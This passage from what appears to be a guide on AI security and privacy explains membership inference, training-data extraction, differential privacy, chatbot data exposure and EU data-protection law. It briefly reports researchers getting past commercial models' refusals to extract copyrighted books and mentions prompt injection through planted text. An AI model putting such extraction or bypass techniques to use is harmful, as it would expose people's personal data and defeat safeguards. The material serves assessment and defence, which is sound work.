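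Limiting the number of requests won't catch this attack, because a few requests may be enough. The operator should also cap the length of answers, the number of steps an agent may take, and the money each user or task can spend. The manufacturer pays its provider for every token, so without a spending cap it might first learn of the attack from its monthly bill.

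## Recovering personal data from a trained model

A model can leak personal data even if nobody breaks into the files it was trained on. Training leaves traces of some examples in the weights, and those traces affect the model's answers. An attacker who queries the model may be able to learn that a person's record was in the training data, work out a missing detail about that person, or get the model to repeat the record word for word.

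### Why models memorise some examples

A language model can predict most of its training text from general patterns. For example, "sincerely" is a good guess after "Yours" at the end of any letter. But a model that had learned only patterns would have a one in ten billion chance of guessing a stranger's phone number if its ten digits were random, so a model's loss on those digits can fall well below that of random guessing only if its weights store the number.

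Repetition makes this more likely, because each pass over a text adjusts the weights towards it again. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a model with 140 million weights, using a score called AUC. AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. Longer examples and those that came late in training were also easier to detect.

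Unusual strings can survive later training. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on emails from Enron, a collapsed US energy company, and then trained to follow instructions. Most of the personal data was still extractable afterwards. The later training may have partly overwritten email addresses, which resemble ordinary language, but hardly changed unusual strings of digits.

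Outliers are the third group at risk. Adding one more typical patient to the thousands in a hospital model's training data barely changes the model, but adding a patient with a unique combination of illnesses can considerably change its predictions for similar cases. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a model sometimes has to memorise such examples to reach nearly the best possible accuracy. Developers therefore can't always remove memorisation without making the model less accurate.

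### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference can be harmful even if the attacker already has the whole record. If a model's training data came only from patients with a particular disease, showing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

The simplest attack classifies a record as training data if the model's loss on it is low. This confuses memorised records with easy ones. A clear photograph of a horse has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data.

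Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, solved this by measuring how hard each record is. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps:

1. Train many "shadow" models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Get each model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
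3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the rest.
4. Query the target model and compare how well its value fits the two curves.

The comparison is a ratio:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose φ averages 6 in the models trained with a record and 3 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If φ is 5.5 for the target model, the ratio is e³, or about 20, so that value is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data. Both averages correspond to confidence above 95%, so a single threshold for all records could easily miss the difference.

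### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that try to tell whether a person's data was used to train a model. The first is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first seriously endangers anybody. They therefore recommend setting a low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% of people outside the training data, and reporting the share of people in the training data that the attack detects at that rate.

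The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. These results are for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An earlier attack aimed at outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

As with detecting copiers, false alarms can outnumber correct results when few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) were in the training data. The attack detects 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

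- true positives: 100 × 0.10 = 10
- false positives: 9,900 × 0.01 = 99
- chance that a positive is right: 10 / (10 + 99) ≈ 9%

This would be poor evidence in court, but it could still do harm. The attacker has narrowed 10,000 people down to 109, each about nine times as likely as before to be a member. A blackmailer could investigate all 109 by other means. An insurer could quietly raise the price for everyone on the list without needing proof, which would also harm the 99 people who were never in the data.

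The result also depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. If half the candidates were members, perhaps because the attacker had a clinic's appointment list, 91% of the people flagged by the same test would be members. If 1% of candidates were members but the false alarm rate was only 0.1%, about half of those flagged would be members.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA against models trained to limit overfitting, the tendency to fit training examples much better than new ones. They reduced overfitting by varying the images and limiting the weights. In a third set-up, they also started from a model already trained on a large public image collection.

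| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on new images | Members detected at 0.1% false alarms | Positives that are right, if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA set-up | 93.6% | 10.3% | 95% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 67% |
| Less overfitting, pre-trained model | 97.0% | 0.5% | 49% |

The last column uses a stricter threshold, meant to produce 0.001% false alarms. The attacker sets it without seeing the target's training data. In these experiments, the developer gained both privacy and accuracy. However, a positive result is still a strong clue, because it raises the chance that a person is in the data from 1% to 49%.

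### Do these tests work on language models?

Developers usually train a language model on much of its text only once, so each document changes the model very little. LiRA also takes an enormous amount of compute at this scale, since each shadow model is another language model.

Hayes and colleagues ran strong attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, training more than 4,000 reference models in all. When the target models were trained with one pass over a typical amount of data, the attacks' AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend by model size. Strong attacks can detect some members of the training data, but only moderately well, and few outsiders could afford to repeat this against a commercial model.

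Attacks that need less computation had reportedly scored higher, at around 0.8. Many of those results came from comparing Wikipedia articles written before 2017, which were in the training data, with articles written after 2023, which could not have been. A test can separate these by topic or style alone. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrated this using classifiers that had no access to the language model. One that only counted words identified 94.7% of the articles in the training data at a 5% false-alarm rate, much better than the best published attack on the same articles.

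In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fair comparison by using open models whose developers had shuffled the training text and saved copies of the model during training. They compared text that one saved copy had already processed with text that came later in the same shuffled sequence. Six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion weights scored between 0.487 and 0.513, no better than chance. The researchers did not have the resources to include LiRA.

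In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found a stronger membership signal. They matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality, then ran 18 attacks on models with up to 32 billion weights. The best average AUC was 0.68. A simple attack that compares a text's loss with how far ordinary software can compress it averaged 0.59 on pre-training text and 0.78 on data from a later stage, which included curated mathematics problems. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed scores by as much as 0.42.

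These results can be reconciled because ordinary web text seen once is very hard to detect, while small, curated datasets used late in training are easier to detect. Part of Shi's signal may still come from differences between the member and non-member texts. Shi's team removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training text, and Wang and colleagues warn that filtering only one group can itself create such differences. A word-counting classifier could not separate Shi's groups, but a subtler difference might remain.

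The boundary between members and non-members of the training set can also be unclear. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that supposed non-members often share long phrases with the training text. If a developer excluded someone's web page but included ten pages that quoted it, the page's non-member label would be a poor measure of that person's privacy.

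Outsiders face a more basic obstacle, which is that they lack suitable examples of text the model did not see. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can establish a test's false-alarm rate without such examples. A blogger who suspects that a company used her posts can't supply posts that match them in every relevant way but that the company left out. A developer can create a suitable comparison set by setting aside a random part of the data before training. The problem therefore weakens outsiders' accusations much more than a developer's own tests.

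### Reconstructing a detail or a face

It can be easy to reconstruct personal data when an organisation releases exact statistics. If the average salary of ten employees is £40,000 and the average without Ann is £38,000, Ann earns 10 × 40,000 − 9 × 38,000 = £58,000. A model is a far more complicated summary of its data, but similar reasoning can sometimes recover personal data from it.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a record and wants the rest. Suppose the attacker knows a patient's age, medicines and treatment result, but not whether the patient has HIV. The attacker enters the record twice, once with HIV and once without, and picks the version for which the model gives the known result a higher probability.

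A model that has learned a real link between a medicine and a disease can help an attacker guess the diagnosis of anyone who takes the medicine, including people outside the training data. A correct guess about someone therefore doesn't prove that the model leaked that person's record. If the guesses were right for 72% of people in the training data and 70% of similar people outside it, only the two-point difference would be evidence of leakage. Guesses based on the link itself may still invade people's privacy, but removing those people's records from the training data would not prevent such guesses.

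In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to create a likeness of its training data. With a face-recognition model, the attacker starts from a blank or random image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the model's score for "Ann". The result may resemble Ann if all the training images with that label show her, whereas a label such as "dog", which covers many animals, produces a mixture of them. Vassilev and colleagues note that inversion produces images similar to the training data but does not directly recover the originals.

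Researchers have also recovered actual training examples from small classifiers, but one method needs the model's weights, and another assumes that the attacker already knows every training record except one. These attacks are most relevant to an organisation that plans to publish a model trained on a small, sensitive dataset.

### Making a model repeat its training text

Extraction attacks recover the training records themselves. In an early demonstration in 2020, researchers generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them had been in the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. In 2023, another team found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it produce training text instead. OpenAI had trained the model to behave like a chatbot, which hid the memorised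 text but didn't remove it.

The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known training document and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. An attacker may need less than that. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent the open model GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, its replies included 374 different email addresses from the Enron messages in its training data.

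The researchers counted only addresses they could find in the training data, since a model can easily invent an address that looks real. An attacker usually can't check this. A phone number the model made up may still belong to somebody by coincidence, without having leaked from the training data.

Much longer passages are also recoverable. Researchers had already extracted whole books almost word for word from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tried thirteen books on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 at first refused, so the researchers had to get past their safeguards. The team counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words,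 to exclude coincidental matches.

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from the most successful run, and the settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models by safety. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The team had chosen mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised, and popular books are copied and quoted many times online, whereas a private person's medical letter would probably appear once, if at all. The experiment shows that commercial safeguards did not reliably stop models from reproducing memorised text in 2025, but it does not estimate the risk to such a letter. All four models are now well out of date.

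An attacker can sometimes detect that a record was in the training data without being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 examples that LiRA, a membership inference attack, rated most likely to be in the training data, and found that 713 of them were. Even the easiest of those 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer that tests only for copied text could therefore miss that an attacker can tell which records were used in training.

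Customers who can fine-tune a model may be able to recover more personal data from it than those who can only query it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning access increased the leakage of personal data memorised during pre-training.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. A training method M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible finished models:

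Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and the small number δ (delta) allows for a rare failure of that limit. When both are 0, the record makes no difference.

The definition also caps a membership inference attack's detection rate at e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attack with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect at most about 7.4% of members. That rules out the attack in the earlier example, which detected 10%. At ε = 19.61, the value the US Census Bureau used for its 2020 release, e^ε is about 330 million and the cap rules out almost nothing. The real leakage may be much smaller, but the guarantee doesn't show that. An assessor therefore needs to know ε to judge a claim that a model is "differentially private".

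Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. They calculate the adjustment that each example would make to the weights, shrink any that exceeds a fixed size, add the adjustments together and add random noise to the total. The noise hides one person's phone number but not a pattern shared by thousands of examples. As a result, the model also learns less from rare cases.

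Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows how much performance a language model can lose when trained with differential privacy. Google trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch at ε = 2, using the same data mixture as Gemma 2. These are its scores on three tests, in per cent.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
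| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe, so private training does not explain the whole gap. Google says private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. But the developers found no memorised text in the privately trained model when they tested it on about a million training samples, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

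VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. Some documents could appear up to seven times in the training mixture, and each copy counts as a separate record. For seven copies together, the limit on ε rises to about 14, so e^ε can reach about 1.2 million. The guarantee is similarly weaker for someone whose address appears on many different pages. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about whole groups, such as the share of patients in the data who smoke.

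Many developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, because this takes less compute. This protects the fine-tuning records but not anything the model memorised in pre-training.

### Cheaper remedies and their gaps

Removing duplicates is the first step, since repeated text is most at risk. Software can easily find identical pages, but it may miss the same phone number in fifty different articles. Developers can also search for names and numbers and delete them before training. Training for fewer passes over the data and reducing overfitting also help. None of these measures guarantees protection for a particular person, and an unusual record may remain exposed even if it appears only once.

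Output filters block replies that contain memorised text or personal details. They are quick to add and can stop accidental leaks. But a filter that looks for long exact copies can miss short or slightly altered ones, and one that blocks every phone number will also block a company's public helpline. Filters offer no protection once someone has the weights. Hiding confidence scores makes membership inference harder but, like filtering, removes nothing from the model.

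Unlearning tries to remove a record's influence after training. Deleting the record and retraining from the start is reliable, but too expensive to do for a large model every time one person asks. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model no longer produces the text. It is hard to show that the information is gone, because the model may withhold it under one prompt and reveal it under another. A developer should compare the altered model with one trained without the record, using strong membership tests as well as direct questions.

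### Testing a model before release

The assessor should begin before training, because the most useful tests need preparation. The developer keeps a random sample of records out of the training data, with all of one person's records on the same side of the split. It also adds "canaries", artificial records that appear nowhere else, such as a sentence giving an invented person a random six-digit code. If the trained model assigns the real code a higher probability than all 999,999 alternatives, the chance of that happening by luck is one in a million. Adding some canaries once and others ten or a hundred times shows how much repetition the model needs to memorise them.

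After training, the assessor can work from the cheapest test to the most expensive:

1. **Compare losses.** Divide the average loss on the non-members by the average loss on the training data. Jebreel and colleagues found that this ratio closely tracked LiRA's success. It was 71 for their most exposed CIFAR-10 model and 1.36 for the least exposed. A low ratio is reassuring about the average record but can hide a few exposed outliers.
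2. **Try to extract text.** Give the model the beginnings of training documents, especially repeated ones and those containing personal details, and check the replies against the data. Test the model both with and without its output filters, and try each prompt many times.
3. **Run a membership attack.** Use LiRA if the model is small enough, and report detection at 0.1% false alarms. This needs many non-members. With only 1,000, a single false alarm already uses up the whole 0.1%.
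4. **Look at the worst cases.** Check rare groups and outliers separately. Jebreel and colleagues found that the records flagged at very low false-alarm rates changed considerably when they repeated the training, so protecting only the people flagged in one run would leave others exposed.

The tests should match the access that users will have. If customers can fine-tune the model, the assessor should test it after fine-tuning. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the assessor should rely on the results without filters. A failed test may justify removing data and retraining, using differential privacy, or restricting who can query the model. Whether the law treats the model itself as personal data is a separate question.

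The manufacturer in the earlier example keeps its personnel files in a searchable index, so they are not in the model's weights. If it fine-tuned a model on old customer complaints to teach it the company's style, customers' personal data could end up in the weights. It should first remove names and contact details from the complaints and add a few canaries. Anything it might later have to delete should stay in the index, where it can remove a file without retraining a model.

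## Personal and confidential data exposed when AI is used

Personal data can be exposed even if it is kept out of a model's weights. People type it into chatbots, upload it in files and copy it into search indexes, and the software around the model often stores all of it. Criminals, colleagues and tracking companies can access the stored data without knowing anything about machine learning.

### How a security failure harms a person

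ENISA connects each of the three basic security properties to a way in which people can come to harm.

A loss of confidentiality discloses personal data to people who have no right to it. Sometimes the disclosure happens only when datasets are combined. For example, if a pharmacy's sales list shows that customer 4471 buys insulin, and a leaked chatbot log shows customer 4471's email address, someone with both files can identify the customer as a diabetic.

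A loss of integrity can lead an automated system to misclassify someone and deny them a service. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to detect fraud, and a clerk merges a claimant's record with that of a namesake who has a conviction. The model rates the claimant as high risk and the office stops the payments, even though nobody has read a file without permission. ENISA attributes this kind of harm to poor or biased data, so it can happen without an attacker, but someone could also cause it deliberately by poisoning the data.

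When a service depends on AI, a loss of availability cuts people off from their own data. If ransomware locks the AI search system a clinic uses to find patients' records, a doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient without knowing about an allergy. An assessor who asks only who could read the data will miss this harm, as well as the harm to the benefits claimant.

### Stolen accounts and exposed conversations

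Criminals can read someone's chatbot conversations by stealing the account. According to ANSSI, they took more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023 and resold them on forums. They used infostealers, malware that collects saved passwords and session cookies from a victim's browser. A session cookie keeps a person logged in, so a thief who copies it can often enter the account without the password or the code sent to the owner's phone. The malware runs on the user's computer, so the attack doesn't require a flaw in OpenAI's systems.

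That figure dates from ChatGPT's early days and is a poor guide to the current number of stolen accounts. Attackers still use the method, as the fake Claude software in Anthropic's 2026 report shows. A victim should remove the malware first, then log out of every session and change the password.

Conversations with chatbots can reveal far more than a list of web searches. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) points out that people describe medical symptoms, legal problems and personal circumstances to chatbots, and the details build up over a long conversation. A search for "employment tribunal deadline" could come from a law student, but a request to improve a grievance letter may name the writer's employer, manager and illness, which is enough information to blackmail the writer or fake a convincing email from their lawyer.

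Thieves can read users' conversations without breaking into individual accounts if a company leaves its stored data exposed. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found an exposed cloud storage area belonging to 302.ai, a platform that offers AI models from many developers. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reports business documents. The files included customer-support logs about sex dolls, from customers who may never have heard of 302.ai. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied anything, but that doesn't rule it out.

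Some services expose conversations without a break-in. Bekos and colleagues examined the websites of 42 chatbot platforms, including specialist ones for health, legal and educational questions. They modified a browser to record which user action triggered each data transfer and how the website's scripts obtained the text. Half of the platforms sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' exact prompts. A title alone can do harm, since a chatbot might automatically name a conversation "Coping with an HIV diagnosis". Many platforms also sent the user's email address, which lets a tracker link the conversation to a person. The study measured only what left the browser, so it can't show what the tracking companies did with the data.

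Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) warns that employers may also see conversations through workplace tools, courts through legal proceedings, and strangers through public sharing. In 2025, Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link and marked as discoverable, and OpenAI withdrew the option. In May of that year, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. This duty stopped applying to new conversations in September. Deleting a conversation is still worthwhile, but copies may remain.

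### What staff paste into public chatbots

In 2023, Samsung employees entered sensitive information about semiconductor technology into ChatGPT. ANSSI cites the case as an example of an accidental leak by employees. Companies have little reason to publicise such mistakes, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often they happen.

Once an employee sends the text, the company no longer controls it. Depending on the terms of the account, the provider may store it, let its staff review it, or train a model on it. On some of the platforms that Bekos and colleagues tested, a tracking company would also receive it. If the employee used a company account, an administrator can probably find out exactly what was sent and ask the provider to delete it, but if the account was personal, the company may have to rely on the employee to say what was sent.

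*Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) advises companies whose data may have been exposed through a public AI app to verify the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the risk and check whether they have to notify anyone. Deleting the conversation may destroy the only record of what it contained, so staff should first save a copy in a restricted place. They should replace any password or access key in the text immediately, without waiting for the rest of the investigation.

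A ban on public chatbots is hard to enforce when people can use their phones. Giving staff an approved service with suitable terms removes most of the temptation, and a filter can warn them before they send something that looks like a key or a customer's bank details. The filter would miss an unreleased chip design, because nothing about its format marks it as secret.

### Assistants that see more than their users should

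An internal assistant can expose confidential files to the organisation's own staff. In the manufacturer's case, this happens if the chatbot's index ignores the permissions on personnel files. But even if the chatbot follows every permission, it may reveal too much because the permissions may be wrong.

Suppose someone in the finance department saved a salary spreadsheet three years ago in a folder that the whole company can open. Nobody came across it among 400,000 other files. When an employee asks the new chatbot "What does a team leader earn here?", its search finds the spreadsheet in a second. The employee has done nothing improper, and the chatbot has opened only files the employee was allowed to open.

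The manufacturer should therefore look for sensitive files with wide permissions before it switches the chatbot on. The search software should also check the user's permissions for every search, before any passage reaches the model, because a check made only when the index was built would be out of date as soon as somebody changed jobs. Telling the model in the system prompt to keep salaries private is no substitute, because the model would already have the figures and could reveal them.

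ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If a chatbot summarises a confidential contract, the summary and the stored conversation containing it are also confidential. An answer drawn from several documents should be classified at the level of the most sensitive one, and sometimes higher, because the combination can reveal something that no single document does. For example, a shared calendar may show that a colleague is away every second Tuesday, and an expenses file may show taxi fares to a cancer hospital on the same days, which together suggest that the colleague is being treated for cancer.

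### Links to internal networks

The potential damage grows as an organisation connects AI to more of its systems. ANSSI calls for strict separation, both physical and between uses. It is especially concerned about AI in classified environments and in a company's operational processes.

The weak point is often a shared service account, which the AI system uses to log in to other software. Suppose the manufacturer connects its chatbot to the payroll system so that staff can ask how much holiday they have left. The quickest way is to create one service account that can read every employee's record, but the payroll software's default role also lets that account change bank details. An attacker who steals the login, or manipulates the model's output with planted text as in EchoLeak, then has far more access than a holiday question requires.

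A safer design passes the employee's identity to the payroll system, which returns only that person's holiday balance. Alternatively, the payroll system can export the balances every night to a separate database, and the chatbot can be limited to reading that database. The balance may then be a day out of date, but someone who breaks into the chatbot can't use it to reach the bank details.

### What EU law requires

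The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. This usually includes personnel files and chat logs. The GDPR would mostly not cover Samsung's chip technology, so a company in that position has to rely on contracts and trade secret law. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, has the main duties. The manufacturer is the controller for its chatbot, even though another company runs the model.

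**Security of processing.** ENISA stresses that the GDPR treats security as a principle of data protection, and that processing without appropriate security is unlawful. A breach does not automatically prove that security was inadequate, since Article 32 requires measures that suit the risk to people's rights and freedoms, not to the company's finances. ENISA warns that companies which think only in financial terms tend to put off spending on security. If a company estimates a 2% annual chance of a personnel leak that would cost it €100,000, its expected loss is €2,000 a year. A €10,000 permission filter then looks like poor value, but only because the calculation omits the harm to employees, such as one whose colleagues would learn about a psychiatric diagnosis.

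**Protection by design.** Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a controller must build in safeguards when it designs a system and keep them in place while the system runs. One example the GDPR gives is pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. The manufacturer might pseudonymise customers' complaints before indexing them, and leave medical certificates out of the index.

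**Breach notification.** The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes loss and alteration as well as disclosure, so it covers all three of ENISA's harms. The controller must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The 72 hours include weekends. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. If the breach happens at a company's AI provider, the company depends on the provider to report it promptly, and their contract should specify how.

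In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, which is already the threshold for telling individuals. The deadline for notifying the authority would rise to 96 hours. The table applies the current and proposed thresholds to four incidents.

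| Incident | Notify the authority now? | Under the proposal? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk pastes a product manual into a public chatbot | No, it contains no personal data | No | No |
| The company loses an encrypted disk of chat logs but has a backup, and the key is safe | Probably not | No | No |
| A clerk pastes in a customer's name, address and complaint about a late delivery | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
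| The chatbot shows employees' diagnoses to the whole staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Authorities would no longer hear about leaks like the third incident. One such leak does little harm, but a hundred reports about the same chatbot could reveal a pattern. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, nevertheless supports the higher threshold and the longer deadline. So does the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that both bodies expect the changes to reduce paperwork without weakening protection.

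### When the model itself counts as personal data

If a model has memorised personal data, the law may treat the weights as personal data too. The Irish data protection authority asked about this in September 2024, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) followed in December. The EDPB decided that nobody can assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

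- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model itself
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

To decide whether a model is anonymous, authorities must consider every means of identifying people that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. The same model might therefore count as anonymous if only a company's employees can use it, but not if the developer publishes the weights. A model built to supply personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

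The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data. A good average result in a membership inference test would not be enough if a few unusual patients remained exposed. The EDPB lists evidence that could support a developer's claim that a model is anonymous, including careful selection of sources, removal of unnecessary personal data, limits on overfitting and differential privacy. It sets no numerical threshold, so a developer cannot know in advance that, say, differential privacy with ε = 2 will be enough.

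If the weights contain personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for keeping and using them, and stealing them is probably a notifiable data breach. A company that deploys someone else's model must also check whether the developer trained it lawfully, and the check should be more thorough when the deployment poses more risk. The EDPB suggests looking at where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement.

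If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to the model's later operation, provided that operation involves no personal data, though authorities could still punish the developer for the original training. This gives developers a reason to remove personal data from their models, but it also lets them keep much of the benefit of collecting it.

### Pseudonyms and an unfinished reform

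A later judgment made it matter more who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the commenters that it would. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone. Deloitte might be unable to identify the commenters even though the Board could. But the Board still had to inform the commenters of who would receive their data, because that duty depends on what the Board knew when it collected the comments.

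Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the ruling as support for the view that whether data is personal depends on whether the particular holder can identify the people it concerns. The case was about the data protection rules for EU institutions, but those rules define personal data as the GDPR does. If the manufacturer removed names from complaints and sent them to an AI provider that had no realistic way to identify the customers, the complaints might not be personal data in the provider's hands. They would remain personal data for the manufacturer, which would still have to tell customers about the provider. Removing names may not be enough, because a complaint about "the crane that fell on our school" identifies its author to anyone who reads the local news.

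The Commission wanted the Digital Omnibus to narrow the definition of personal data. The EDPB and EDPS urged lawmakers to reject this, arguing that it went beyond the court's rulings. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and clarify the rules on pseudonymisation instead. The member states also rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU portal for reporting incidents and preferred one entry point in each country, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

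The member states also support an exemption that would let developers use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to build and run AI systems, with added safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticises their position for opening personal data to AI training at the expense of privacy. None of this is law yet, because negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. An assessor should continue to apply the current definition and the 72-hour deadline.

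### Where security advice and privacy law pull apart

Defenders want logs of what users asked, what the model read and what it did, so that they can detect prompt injection or a stolen account. Those logs also contain private conversations like those 302.ai exposed. The EDPB accepts that improving threat detection can be a legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds for using personal data without consent. The organisation must still show that the monitoring works, that no less intrusive method would be enough, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest.

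Keeping logs for less time reduces how much a thief can steal. If the manufacturer's 400 office staff each ask ten questions a day on 250 days a year, a year's log contains a million questions. A log of only the last 21 working days contains 84,000, less than a tenth as many. But if investigators discovered an attack after three months, the relevant conversations would already have been deleted.

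A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for about a month and, for a year, a thinner record of the time, the account, the documents retrieved and the tools used. The thinner record would leave out users' questions, but after an attack like EchoLeak, security staff could still use it to see which files the assistant had opened alongside the malicious email. It would still be personal data, since it might reveal that an employee had looked up the maternity policy. The company should therefore restrict who can read it and tell staff that it exists. Security staff can keep the full text of suspicious conversations for longer.

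Identity checks create a similar problem. A provider that asks users it suspects of copying or crime to prove who they are may accumulate passport scans, which are more attractive to thieves than the accounts the checks were meant to protect. The provider can reduce the risk by recording only that a person passed the check and deleting the scan.

Records that nobody can alter are harder to reconcile with privacy law. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend an append-only ledger of changes to training data, in which users can add entries but not remove them, so that a poisoner cannot hide the evidence. But under the GDPR, people can often require an organisation to erase their data. The agencies acknowledge that an organisation may need to delete older material, but the only reason they give is that it is no longer relevant.

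One solution is to keep the personal data outside the ledger and record only a hash of it. An ordinary hash is too weak to protect short data such as phone numbers. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second could try them all in under 17 minutes. The organisation should therefore combine each record with its own long random key before hashing it, and store that key separately. If it later deletes the record and the key, the ledger entry remains intact but can no longer be used to recover the number.

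The two sets of demands also conflict when a developer wants to prove that its model is anonymous. Privacy law favours deleting the training data as soon as the developer no longer needs it, but tests for memorisation require some of those records. A developer that has deleted everything cannot test the model against attacks that researchers publish later. A developer could keep a small random sample on an isolated machine and delete the rest, but the sample may leave out the unusual records that are most at risk.

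## Rating the threats: a worked assessment

An organisation can't defend equally well against every attack, so assessors have to rank them. They commonly score each threat for likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. For attacks on AI, likelihood is harder to score than impact, because some attacks are everyday crimes and others have only happened in a laboratory.

### Grading the evidence

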